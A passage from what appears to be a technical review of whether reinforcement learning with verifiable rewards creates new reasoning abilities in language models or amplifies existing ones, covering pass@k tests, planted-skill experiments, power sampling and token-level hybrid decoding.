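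One example concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point away from the origin. It still reached the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RLVR-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged each one three times. They reported results for solutions that passed at least one check, most checks, or all three. The base model caught up with the trained model, and sometimes overtook it, when only final answers counted. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with up to 1,024 samples per problem, when the reasoning also had to be correct. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after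 the base model's training data ended. The base model also quickly found sound solutions on MATH-500 and AMC23, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva.

The judge is the weakest part of this experiment because repeated checks by one model can all miss the same kind of error. At K = 1,024, a few misjudged solutions can change whether a problem counts as solved, though Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the hardest cases by hand. If the judgments are broadly right, ordinary pass@k greatly overstates how well base models cover hard competition problems. The result doesn't rule out amplification, since a base model that sometimes reasons soundly might still catch up at some larger K. Wen and colleagues' theory of why RLVR works also describes amplification. If sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does, rewarding correct answers makes the existing sound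 reasoning more common.

Lucky answers might also explain why some rare successes never become reliable. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied training problems that models initially solved less than 10% of the time. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 30% of these problems stayed below 10% in all three training runs, even though the model sometimes solved them. Another 26% improved in all three. Replaying earlier successes, so that every group of eight attempts contained exactly one, did not help with the problems that stayed below 10%. Loosening the limits on how far each update can move the model did not help either.

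The correct attempts on these problems often contained incoherent or mistaken steps. The updates from these attempts also had little in common with the updates from other problems, so progress on those did not carry over. A developer therefore can't assume that RLVR will amplify success on every problem with a nonzero pass@k.

### Longer training on weaker tasks

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection to Yue and colleagues, arguing that most experiments stayed within a domain such as mathematics, where base models were already well trained, and stopped before the model had explored much. They ran an extended version of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and periodically reset the reference point for the drift penalty.

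Wu and colleagues tested the resulting models with as many as 16,384 attempts per problem. Their conclusions were less favourable than ProRL's, although four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on this study. Overall, the second ProRL model gained 48 problems and lost 175. Newly solved problems made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics and 0.7% within it. This difference supports the idea that RLVR adds more where the base model is weaker, although the model also lost 113 problems outside mathematics.

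On puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked tasks, the trained model matched, trailed or beat the base model at large numbers of attempts, depending on the task. On one graph-colouring task, the trained model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training greatly amplified an existing capability. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. These three tasks are the best evidence in this set of experiments that training created new capabilities.

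Longer training alone does not seem to be enough. When Wu and colleagues trained a similar model with DAPO, the number of problems gained on an olympiad benchmark fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. ProRL's gains may depend on its wider range of tasks or its resets. Nobody has yet separated these factors in a matched experiment.

### Adding interaction rounds

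An agent can fail because it had too few attempts or because each attempt was too short. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, vary both. If an agent makes n attempts at a task, each with at most T rounds of tool use, and c_T of them succeed, then

pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n−c_T, k)/C(n, k)

With T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the formula reduces to ordinary pass@k.

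The tests covered three kinds of task, with 100 problems in each. The first was mathematics without tools, as a control. The second was comparisons that required two independent searches. The third required dependent searches, such as finding a film's director and then looking up that director's nationality. In the search tasks, the agent's only tool searched ten paragraphs supplied with each question.

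Zhai and colleagues trained two agents from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 search problems, one by supervised fine-tuning and one with GRPO. They then gave each agent, including the base agent, 64 attempts per problem, with up to five rounds per attempt. On the dependent-search questions, the base agent solved 77, the GRPO agent 81 and the supervised agent 73.

An exact sign test measures how easily chance could produce these differences. It uses only the problems that exactly one of the two agents solved. If neither agent were better, each of these problems would be equally likely to have been solved by either one. With six such problems, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur in 14 of 64 equally likely outcomes, so p is about 0.22.

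| Comparison on dependent searches | Only the first agent solved | Only the second agent solved | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and base | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Supervised and base | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| GRPO and supervised | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

Zhai and colleagues claim more than the data support when they write that tool-use reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary" and that the new problems lay outside the base agent's reach "at any sampling budget". An agent that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on it, at the 95% confidence level. The base agent could easily solve each of the five new problems once in 50 or 100 attempts.

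Other results from the same experiment also suggest a good deal of noise. The supervised agent, trained only on search, solved 89 of the maths problems while the base agent solved 84, a larger net gain than GRPO's on dependent searches. A GRPO checkpoint from 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 dependent-search questions, just one more than the base agent. But Zhai and colleagues made a separate set of attempts for each limit on rounds, and the final GRPO agent was ahead of the base agent at every limit from one round upwards, so a small real improvement seems more likely than not.

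The paper also describes the expansion as specific to dependent searches, "substantial" there but "small" for independent ones. Yet GRPO gained five problems and lost one in each category. Pooling the categories gives 10 gains and 2 losses, with a p of about 0.04. That is better evidence that GRPO helps with search in general, though nobody planned that test in advance. The dependent questions may also need less chaining than their name suggests, since the base agent still solved 67 of the 100 within 64 attempts when limited to one search per attempt.

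The 9 to 1 split between the two trained agents is the strongest result, although a simple correction for three comparisons would raise its p-value to about 0.06. Zhai and colleagues attribute the split to the learning signal, since both agents trained on the same problems. But the supervised agent was trained on one scripted solution to each problem, with the exact titles of the right paragraphs as its search queries, while the GRPO agent learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts. In 64 attempts at each problem, the supervised agent tried about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the base agent and 46 for the GRPO agent. A larger and more varied set of examples might have narrowed its behaviour less, and in Wu and colleagues' maths experiment, supervised training widened coverage. Each method also had only one full training run, and the sign test doesn't account for variation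 between runs.

Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain is close to amplification. They conclude that GRPO shifted probability among strategies the base agent already had and added few new ones. On the five new problems, the base agent usually found the first paragraph but then asked a poor second question or picked the wrong name. The GRPO agent's first searches were nearly the same, but it copied the right name into the next search, reliably combining steps the base agent could already do.

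### What sampling tests can establish

Sampling tests are much better at confirming amplification than creation. If a base model solves a problem a few times in 1,000 attempts, by sound reasoning, and the trained model solves it nearly every time, training has amplified an existing capability. If the base model never solves it, the test only puts an upper limit on its success rate, and as the string-puzzle example showed, training can reinforce even very rare successes.

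More attempts lower that upper limit but also make a lucky guess more likely, especially when a question has few plausible answers. Without search, the supervised agent in Zhai and colleagues' experiment solved 67% of the comparison questions within 64 attempts, while the base agent solved 6%. Many such questions name both possible answers or need only a yes or no. The supervised agent had probably learned to give a short answer whether or not it had evidence, so the 61-point gain at k = 64 need not reflect new knowledge or reasoning. Programming problems with thorough tests, or puzzles with many possible answers, are much better suited to large k.

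Giving two models the same number of attempts also does not give them the same amount of computation. Reinforcement learning often makes a model's solutions longer, as Wen and colleagues note of DeepSeek's models, so each attempt by the trained model may take more computation. Training itself takes computation too. Zhai and colleagues used 16,000 attempts for GRPO, enough for roughly 700 more attempts at each of the 23 dependent-search questions that the base agent failed. A developer who wants those particular answers and can check them might do better to keep sampling. Training makes more sense when its benefits carry over to new problems, which a developer can measure at small k without settling whether the capability is new.

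## Training experiments in which the starting skills are known

Most of the sampling tests described above started with public models such as Qwen2.5, whose full training data outsiders cannot inspect. If such a model solves a new kind of problem after RLVR, outsiders cannot tell whether it saw similar solutions in pretraining. Several groups have therefore first taught their models the relevant skills, using invented symbols, functions or people, and then applied RLVR. They can test each basic skill separately, keep a particular combination of skills out of the training data, or repeat the experiment without one of the skills.

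Most of these experiments still start from a pretrained Qwen or Llama model. The planted skills are new to the model, but it already tends to work through problems in steps.

### Choosing between two strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each problem replaces the eleven numbers with arbitrary symbols, which makes it harder for the model to rely on familiar sums. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of steps, and must find the result. For example, starting from 5, adding 3 and multiplying by 4 gives 32, which becomes 10. In an inversion problem, the model is given the steps and the result, and must find the starting number.

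The forward strategy follows the steps in order. This is easy for evaluation, but for inversion the model has to carry an unknown through the steps, reach 4x + 1 = 10 and solve it. The backward strategy undoes the steps, starting with the last. In the same problem, dividing 10 by 4 gives 8 (modulo 11), and subtracting 3 gives 5. Either strategy can in principle solve both kinds of problem, but the forward strategy is awkward for inversion and the backward strategy is awkward for evaluation.

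Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions with two to five steps. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward ones, and a third a random mixture. All three solved about 80% of the short problems. GRPO training on problems with six to nine steps then separated them. The forward-only model levelled off near 60% and the backward-only model near 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95%. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems, with one attempt each:

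| Strategy taught | Problem type | Before RLVR | After RLVR on 2–5 steps | After RLVR on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

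Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of the mixed model's gain to strategy selection. The model began by picking a strategy at random, and within about 40 updates it was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. A slower process, strategy improvement, made each strategy more accurate on long problems. This was clearest in the backward-only model, whose accuracy on inversion rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but only when the training problems were harder than those in its fine-tuning data.

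Training produced no new strategy. The forward-only model never learned to work backward, although doing so would have solved the other half of its problems. A shortage of rewards doesn't explain this, because at the model's 11% success rate on long inversion problems, about 60% of groups of eight attempts contain both a pass and a failure, which gave it plenty of updates to learn from. But 11% is close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven symbols, so those updates probably rewarded lucky answers more than sound reasoning.

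The result may reflect narrow fine-tuning as much as RLVR. Qwen2.5's pretraining data almost certainly included backward reasoning, but fine-tuning on thousands of forward solutions in one fixed layout may have made the model very unlikely to produce anything else.

When 90% of the training problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the mixed model's solutions came to use forward reasoning. Someone who only counted reasoning styles might conclude that RLVR favours forward reasoning in general, but the model was matching strategies to problems.

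### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a separate paper from the overtraining study discussed earlier. They taught 25 string functions with meaningless names to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". The model first wrote solutions with the function's code in its prompt, then trained on the correct ones with the code removed. After that, it had to recall what each function did from its name.

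For the RLVR stage, Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets, then trained the model on problems from one set and tested it on problems from the other. Training on single functions gave about 90% accuracy on single functions, less than 25% on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), and almost 0% on longer combinations. Training on pairs raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had seen no combinations of these lengths during RLVR.

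Training on pairs also changed the errors the model made on three-function problems. Before training, its most common error was to analyse one function and ignore the others. That error disappeared after training, and most of the remaining mistakes came from carrying out a single function wrongly.

The starting model did not catch up on hard problems when given more attempts. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Measured at 1,024 attempts, training therefore created new capability on a substantial share of the problems. But on single functions and pairs, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it did in Yue and colleagues' tests. The starting model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so RLVR had successes to amplify. The improvement then carried over to combinations that the model had practically never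 solved.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, the player could answer 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number problems. RLVR on string functions, including pairs, raised this to 35% without any RLVR on Countdown, while RLVR on single string functions raised it only to about 20%. A model without the Countdown preparation failed completely. The skill of combining steps apparently transferred to Countdown, but the model had to learn Countdown's basic skills separately.

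It is less clear whether this skill was new to Llama. The preparation used only single-function problems, which may have taught the model to look for one function and stop. RLVR might then have partly restored an ability the model already had from pretraining.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a similar test and got the opposite result. They chained several evaluation and inversion problems together, so that each used the previous answer. If the supervised examples included chains of two, RLVR greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. Without those examples, RLVR did not help, even though the model could do the individual parts. The results probably differ because Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with longer chains. The models and training settings also differed, so this remains a guess.

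Both groups agree that practising skills separately is a poor way to learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for operations on data structures, such as inserting items into a list and deleting them. RLVR on single operations did little to improve performance on sequences of operations, whereas RLVR on sequences also improved performance on single operations. The gap was largest when a problem split into branches whose results the model later had to merge.

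How hard a combination is depends on its structure as well as its number of steps. In Countdown experiments, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. Expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), remained fragile.

### New shortcuts after a known pretraining

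Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training a small model from scratch on data they generated. The data consisted of strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them. For example, if one rule shortens "ae" to "c" and another shortens "bc" to "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They pretrained the model on long sequences of such steps, each using one rule.

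RLVR then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would have exceeded this limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a". The reward checked the format and the final symbol but not whether each step was valid.

Before RLVR, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, it solved problems in both groups within 16 attempts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check every step with a program. Early in training, the successful solutions applied one rule at a time. After about 12,500 updates, valid shortcuts became more common than these single-rule steps, and the model reused the same shortcuts on many problems.

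RLVR taught the model to perform several known steps as one. This is good evidence that RLVR can create new capabilities, since the pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. The token limit accounts for some of the apparent novelty, though, because a model with a higher limit could in principle have solved the same problems with the original rules.

Pretraining still mattered a great deal. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often shortening steps followed one another in the pretraining data. When these steps rarely came in a row, the model never reliably developed shortcuts, even in a control run where shortening steps were as common overall as in a successful run. The model needed practice at applying rules in succession, as well as knowledge of each rule.

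The rewriting task also helps explain why rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own successful attempts, often does worse than GRPO. With the pairs of string functions, Yuan and colleagues got 15% on new pairs and at most 2.6% on combinations of three from rejection fine-tuning, compared with 64% and 27% from RLVR. Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and some feature, such as an invalid rewrite, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, GRPO changes the probability of that feature in proportion to

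k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If the invalid rewrite appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, the difference between those shares is 1/2 − 5/6, or about −0.33, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to reproduce the whole successful attempt, including the invalid rewrite. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

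### Combining memory with new information

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about invented people. The model memorised some of the facts in training and had to read others in its prompt. For one question, it has to give the occupation of the business partner of a publication's chief editor. The editor's name is in the prompt, but the model has to remember who the partner is and what the partner does.

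The tests had three levels. Some questions followed a chain of relations that appeared in training, though with different people. Others combined familiar relations in a new order. The hardest used at least one relation, such as "advisor", that no training question had included. The table gives accuracy on questions that need both memory and the prompt:

| Training | Familiar chains | New combinations | Unfamiliar relations |
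|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, each skill separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| The same, then RLVR on combined questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Supervised, combined questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Supervised, separate and combined questions | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

Models prepared on only one of the two skills did not generalise well after RLVR. Models prepared on a small number of combined questions did not either, even though they started with about the same accuracy as the model prepared on both skills. That model's lead from RLVR persisted up to 512 attempts per question, while the lead for a model first fine-tuned on combined questions had disappeared by about 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RLVR can create new skills, but only if the model has first mastered the separate skills.

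The last row of the table weakens the case for RLVR in particular, because supervised training on a mixture of all three kinds of question reached 43.3% on unfamiliar relations, most of the way to the RLVR result. The separately trained model answered about a quarter of those questions correctly before RLVR, so RLVR had many correct answers to reinforce from the start. Over three runs, models that learned the separate skills before RLVR averaged 48.8% on unfamiliar relations, compared with 31.5% for models that started with combined questions. The two groups did about equally well on new combinations of familiar relations.

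### Partial rewards and a sudden jump

The largest gain came on a family of puzzles that the starting model never solved. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. They invented a small programming language for it and described it in the prompt. In the puzzle family called HAS, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, but after staged training it solved 100%.

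Ordinary pass-or-fail training made no progress because no attempt succeeded. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The model improved at first but stopped improving after about 100 updates, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. Presumably a program can pass many test cases without detecting the pattern.

Sun and colleagues trained the model with partial rewards first, then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then jumped to nearly 100%. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced a correct program about once every 13 updates. The partial rewards apparently raised the chance of a full solution just enough for the model to learn from the pass-or-fail reward.

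Training on easier puzzles could also work, but only if they resembled the target. Practice on a family about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but practice on a family of similar difficulty that treated the colours as digits of a number did not. With partial rewards on a harder family called PREPEND, the model's score on individual test cases rose a little, but it never wrote a fully correct program.

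At k = 128, the HAS result clearly counts as capability creation, and the model wrote all the programs itself. It is less clear what the model learned. The HAS problems differ mainly in their colour patterns, so one general method solves them all. Programs that detect a pattern in a sequence are a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have learned to express a familiar method in an unfamiliar language. Sun and colleagues regard the strategy itself as new, but they did not test the model's primitive skills separately.

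### Qu's two measurements

Qu's *Primitives and Paths* tries to reconcile such results by measuring two properties of the base model before training. The first, full-solution support, is how often the model finds a complete solution within the largest affordable number of attempts. In practice, this is pass@k at a large k. The second, primitive coverage, is how reliably the model performs each step when the prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the next operation. If a solution has m steps, and the model performs step j correctly with probability qⱼ, then

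primitive coverage = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

With success rates of 99%, 95% and 20% on three steps, coverage is 20%, because one unreliable step can block the whole solution. The two measurements give three regimes:

| Regime | Full-solution support | Primitive coverage | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | High | High | Ordinary RLVR |
| Composition-limited | Low | High | Examples of combinations, easier problems or partial rewards |
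| Acquisition-limited | Low | Low | Teaching the missing skills first |

A model can also appear to have high support but low coverage. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurements. The model may be guessing, or using a method the researcher didn't think of.

To apply the framework, a researcher obtains correct solutions from people, a stronger model or a program, and splits them into steps. The researcher then samples complete attempts from the model, tests it on each step separately and assigns a regime before any RLVR. Qu also proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes. If it succeeds 80% of the time when given two steps but only 2% when starting from the beginning, the difficulty is probably in assembling the solution.

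Qu's own experiments used the string puzzles described in the first section, which combine rotating a string with changing its first digit. All the models in the next table performed both operations almost perfectly on their own. They differed in how many examples of mixed operations they had seen. Each cell shows accuracy with one attempt, before and after RLVR:

| Model | No mixed examples | 100 mixed examples | 300 mixed examples |
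|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without mixed examples, the Qwen models produced no successes for RLVR to reinforce, but 100 examples were enough for them to start improving. The primitive skills seemed to make the mixed examples more useful, because models that had learned only rotation and trained on the same 100 examples solved nothing before or after RLVR.

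However, full-solution support alone was nearly enough to predict which models would improve. The models that improved were exactly those with some successes before RLVR, apart from Gemma, whose rare successes were on the training problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that measuring primitive coverage improves the prediction. There is also no principled threshold yet between "low" and "high" support.

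Support can mislead when answers are easy to guess. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' forward-only model got 11% of long inversion problems right, which would give a pass@64 above 99.9% if the rate were the same on every problem. Qu's framework would then predict easy amplification, but RLVR produced no improvement. Reading some of the successful attempts, which is Qu's check, would be essential here. Qu's regimes plausibly explain the other studies' results after the fact. A stronger test would be to measure a model on tasks such as HAS and PREPEND and predict in advance which it could learn.

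### Supplying skills before reinforcement learning

If a model lacks the skills or successes that RLVR needs, a developer can supply them through mid-training, which is further training on chosen data between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers often choose this data by how much it immediately improves benchmark scores. Qu suggests choosing it by how much the model can then gain from RLVR.

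In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all three kinds of training to test the value of mid-training. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in the training data, using the same total computation. Reinforcement learning helped most on problems slightly beyond what the model could already do. The model could apply its reasoning in rare contexts only if it had seen some examples of those contexts in pretraining, though a small number was enough.

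Some prerequisites are general habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backward from the desired answer. Models that already showed these behaviours improved more under reinforcement learning. A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the behaviours let models that had lacked them make large gains from reinforcement learning.

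Gandhi and colleagues added the behaviours and observed the effect, so their evidence is stronger than a correlation between backtracking and success. It also suggests that a model might perform every arithmetic step correctly and still gain little from RLVR because it never detects when an attempt has gone wrong. Qu's two measurements can miss this problem. Which behaviours matter probably depends on the task, and Gandhi and colleagues leave open which ones would help with programming or creative writing.

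### From small models to larger ones

The experiments with planted skills used models with at most eight billion parameters, and most used far fewer. Their positive results are easier to generalise than their negative ones. If one small model learns a combination it never produced in 1,024 attempts, that is enough to refute the claim that RLVR can never teach a model such a combination. But when a 1.5-billion-parameter model fails to discover a strategy in 1,000 updates, a larger model, a longer run or a more varied set of problems might still succeed. The exact thresholds, such as Qu's 100 examples, are unlikely to hold in other settings.

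Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main test with Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits built from unfamiliar symbols. Fine-tuning taught the model to simplify circuits one gate at a time, but on the harder circuits this took more tokens than the limit allowed, so the model rarely solved them even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, so it had not simply memorised strings.

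*Composition-RL* (2026) also provides some evidence from ordinary mathematics. It joins existing problems in pairs so that the second needs the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after RLVR on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. Practice on pairs therefore seems to help with longer chains in larger models, as it did with string functions. But the gains are in average accuracy on problems the models could often solve anyway, so they provide little evidence about whether training creates new capabilities.

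Results vary more when skills are trained separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RLVR on pairs of isolated maths skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69%, but that models almost always failed problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and moving walls. The model then solved 60–70% of problems with some new combinations of these features. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can merge pieces of code, while a maths problem may need a new idea to connect the two skills. The model still scored close to zero on simulations that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a perfectly repeating path.

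Agent tasks probably fall in between. He et al. found preliminary signs in tool-calling benchmarks that practice on single calls transfers poorly to tasks that need several. Outside such benchmarks, the primitive skills are often hard to list. A string puzzle has two operations that are easy to test, but fixing a bug in a large program might involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing the cause and designing a test, and two experts might divide the work differently. A low score for primitive coverage could then reflect a poor choice of steps, and the developer might use mid-training to teach skills the model already has.

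## Token-level experiments on what reinforcement learning changes

Researchers can also study RLVR by making a small change to how a base model generates text, such as using a different sampling method or forcing one word, and measuring how much of the trained model's gain appears. If most of the gain appears, the base model probably had most of the ability already, and training mainly made the model use it more often.

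### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen a base model without training it. They aim to draw replies from the power distribution

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where p(x) is the base model's probability for a complete reply x, and the sum runs over all possible replies. With α = 4, their usual setting, a reply that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Huang and colleagues' sharpening by reinforcement learning has the same ideal result when β = 1/3.

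Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens a model's output distribution, but it raises each next-token probability to the power α separately. In the earlier example, A was the more likely first token, but the most likely complete reply began with B. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling produces A first about 84% of the time. Sampling from the power distribution produces B first more than 99% of the time, because the one likely continuation after B outweighs the ten less likely ones after A.

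Nobody can compute the sum over all replies, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next block. On MATH500, the model generates nearly nine times as many tokens as usual. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a faster version, typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than ordinary decoding.

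The table gives accuracy with one final answer per problem. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems introduced with Codex. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
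| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For Qwen, power sampling alone came within four points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. The Phi comparison is less informative because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Sampling at low temperature achieved about three quarters of power sampling's gain on Qwen's mathematics.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) doubt that the power distribution itself explains the gains. They find that existing samplers don't reach it with realistic amounts of computation. A simpler method, which writes several replies in parallel and periodically keeps the most probable partial ones, reproduced most of the benefit. When they trained a model to match the distribution much more closely, the trained model beat low-temperature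 sampling only where the base model already suited the task. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that the best α varies between questions, depending on how the model's score for correct answers compares with that for incorrect ones.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried power sampling on harder problems, the 120 from AIME 2022 to 2025. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it that they had trained with GRPO. GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

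Power sampling recovered essentially none of this gain. On the 2022–2024 problems it scored 10.00%, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025 it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling, but greedy decoding did about as well at 13.33%. Across the AIME tests, the share of replies with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% with power sampling, so the limit of 8,192 tokens per reply may have lowered its scores. On the easier MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 18% of GRPO's gain, far less than in Karan and Du's experiments, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6.

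The next experiment used a hybrid of the two models. At each step, the hybrid compares the two models' most probable next tokens, given the same text. If the tokens differ, it uses the trained model's token; otherwise, it samples from the base model. The hybrid used the trained model's token at about 4% of positions and scored 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one from the Llama family.

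The base model's 96% share of the tokens overstates its contribution. Much of a written solution is predictable from the words before it, so two competent models would choose most of the same tokens anyway. The trained model also processes the hybrid's whole reply, and its predictions determine where the replacements happen.

### Sparse changes with large effects

A typical hybrid reply contains about 250 replacements, or 4% of its tokens. The base model continues from each one, so the effects accumulate. The replacements nearly doubled the average reply length, from 3,248 tokens for the base model to 6,217 for the hybrid, close to the trained model's 6,504.

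One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The base model failed in all 16 attempts. It could factor the equation and find two families of solutions, but it never checked whether they overlapped. One hybrid reply had 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section heading, but the trained model's token, "Wait", was used instead. The base model then wrote most of the check, found that (0, 0) belonged to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117.

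The base model could perform the check but did not start it. On the rhombus problem that Wen and colleagues examined, another well-placed "Wait" led the hybrid to reconsider a wrong assumption about the diagonals, but it kept the assumption and answered incorrectly.

Even a few hundred replacements can produce a reply that the base model would almost never write. If the base model chose the trained model's token half the time at each of 250 positions, it would make all 250 choices about once in 10⁷⁵ replies. It doesn't need to match them all to succeed, since most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues classified in successful replies were ordinary changes of wording. But if 20 choices were essential, at the same odds, the base model would get them all right about once in a million attempts. The 4% figure therefore doesn't show whether RLVR amplifies or creates capabilities, because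 that depends on how many of the choices matter and how unlikely the base model was to make them.

### Forced openings and pauses

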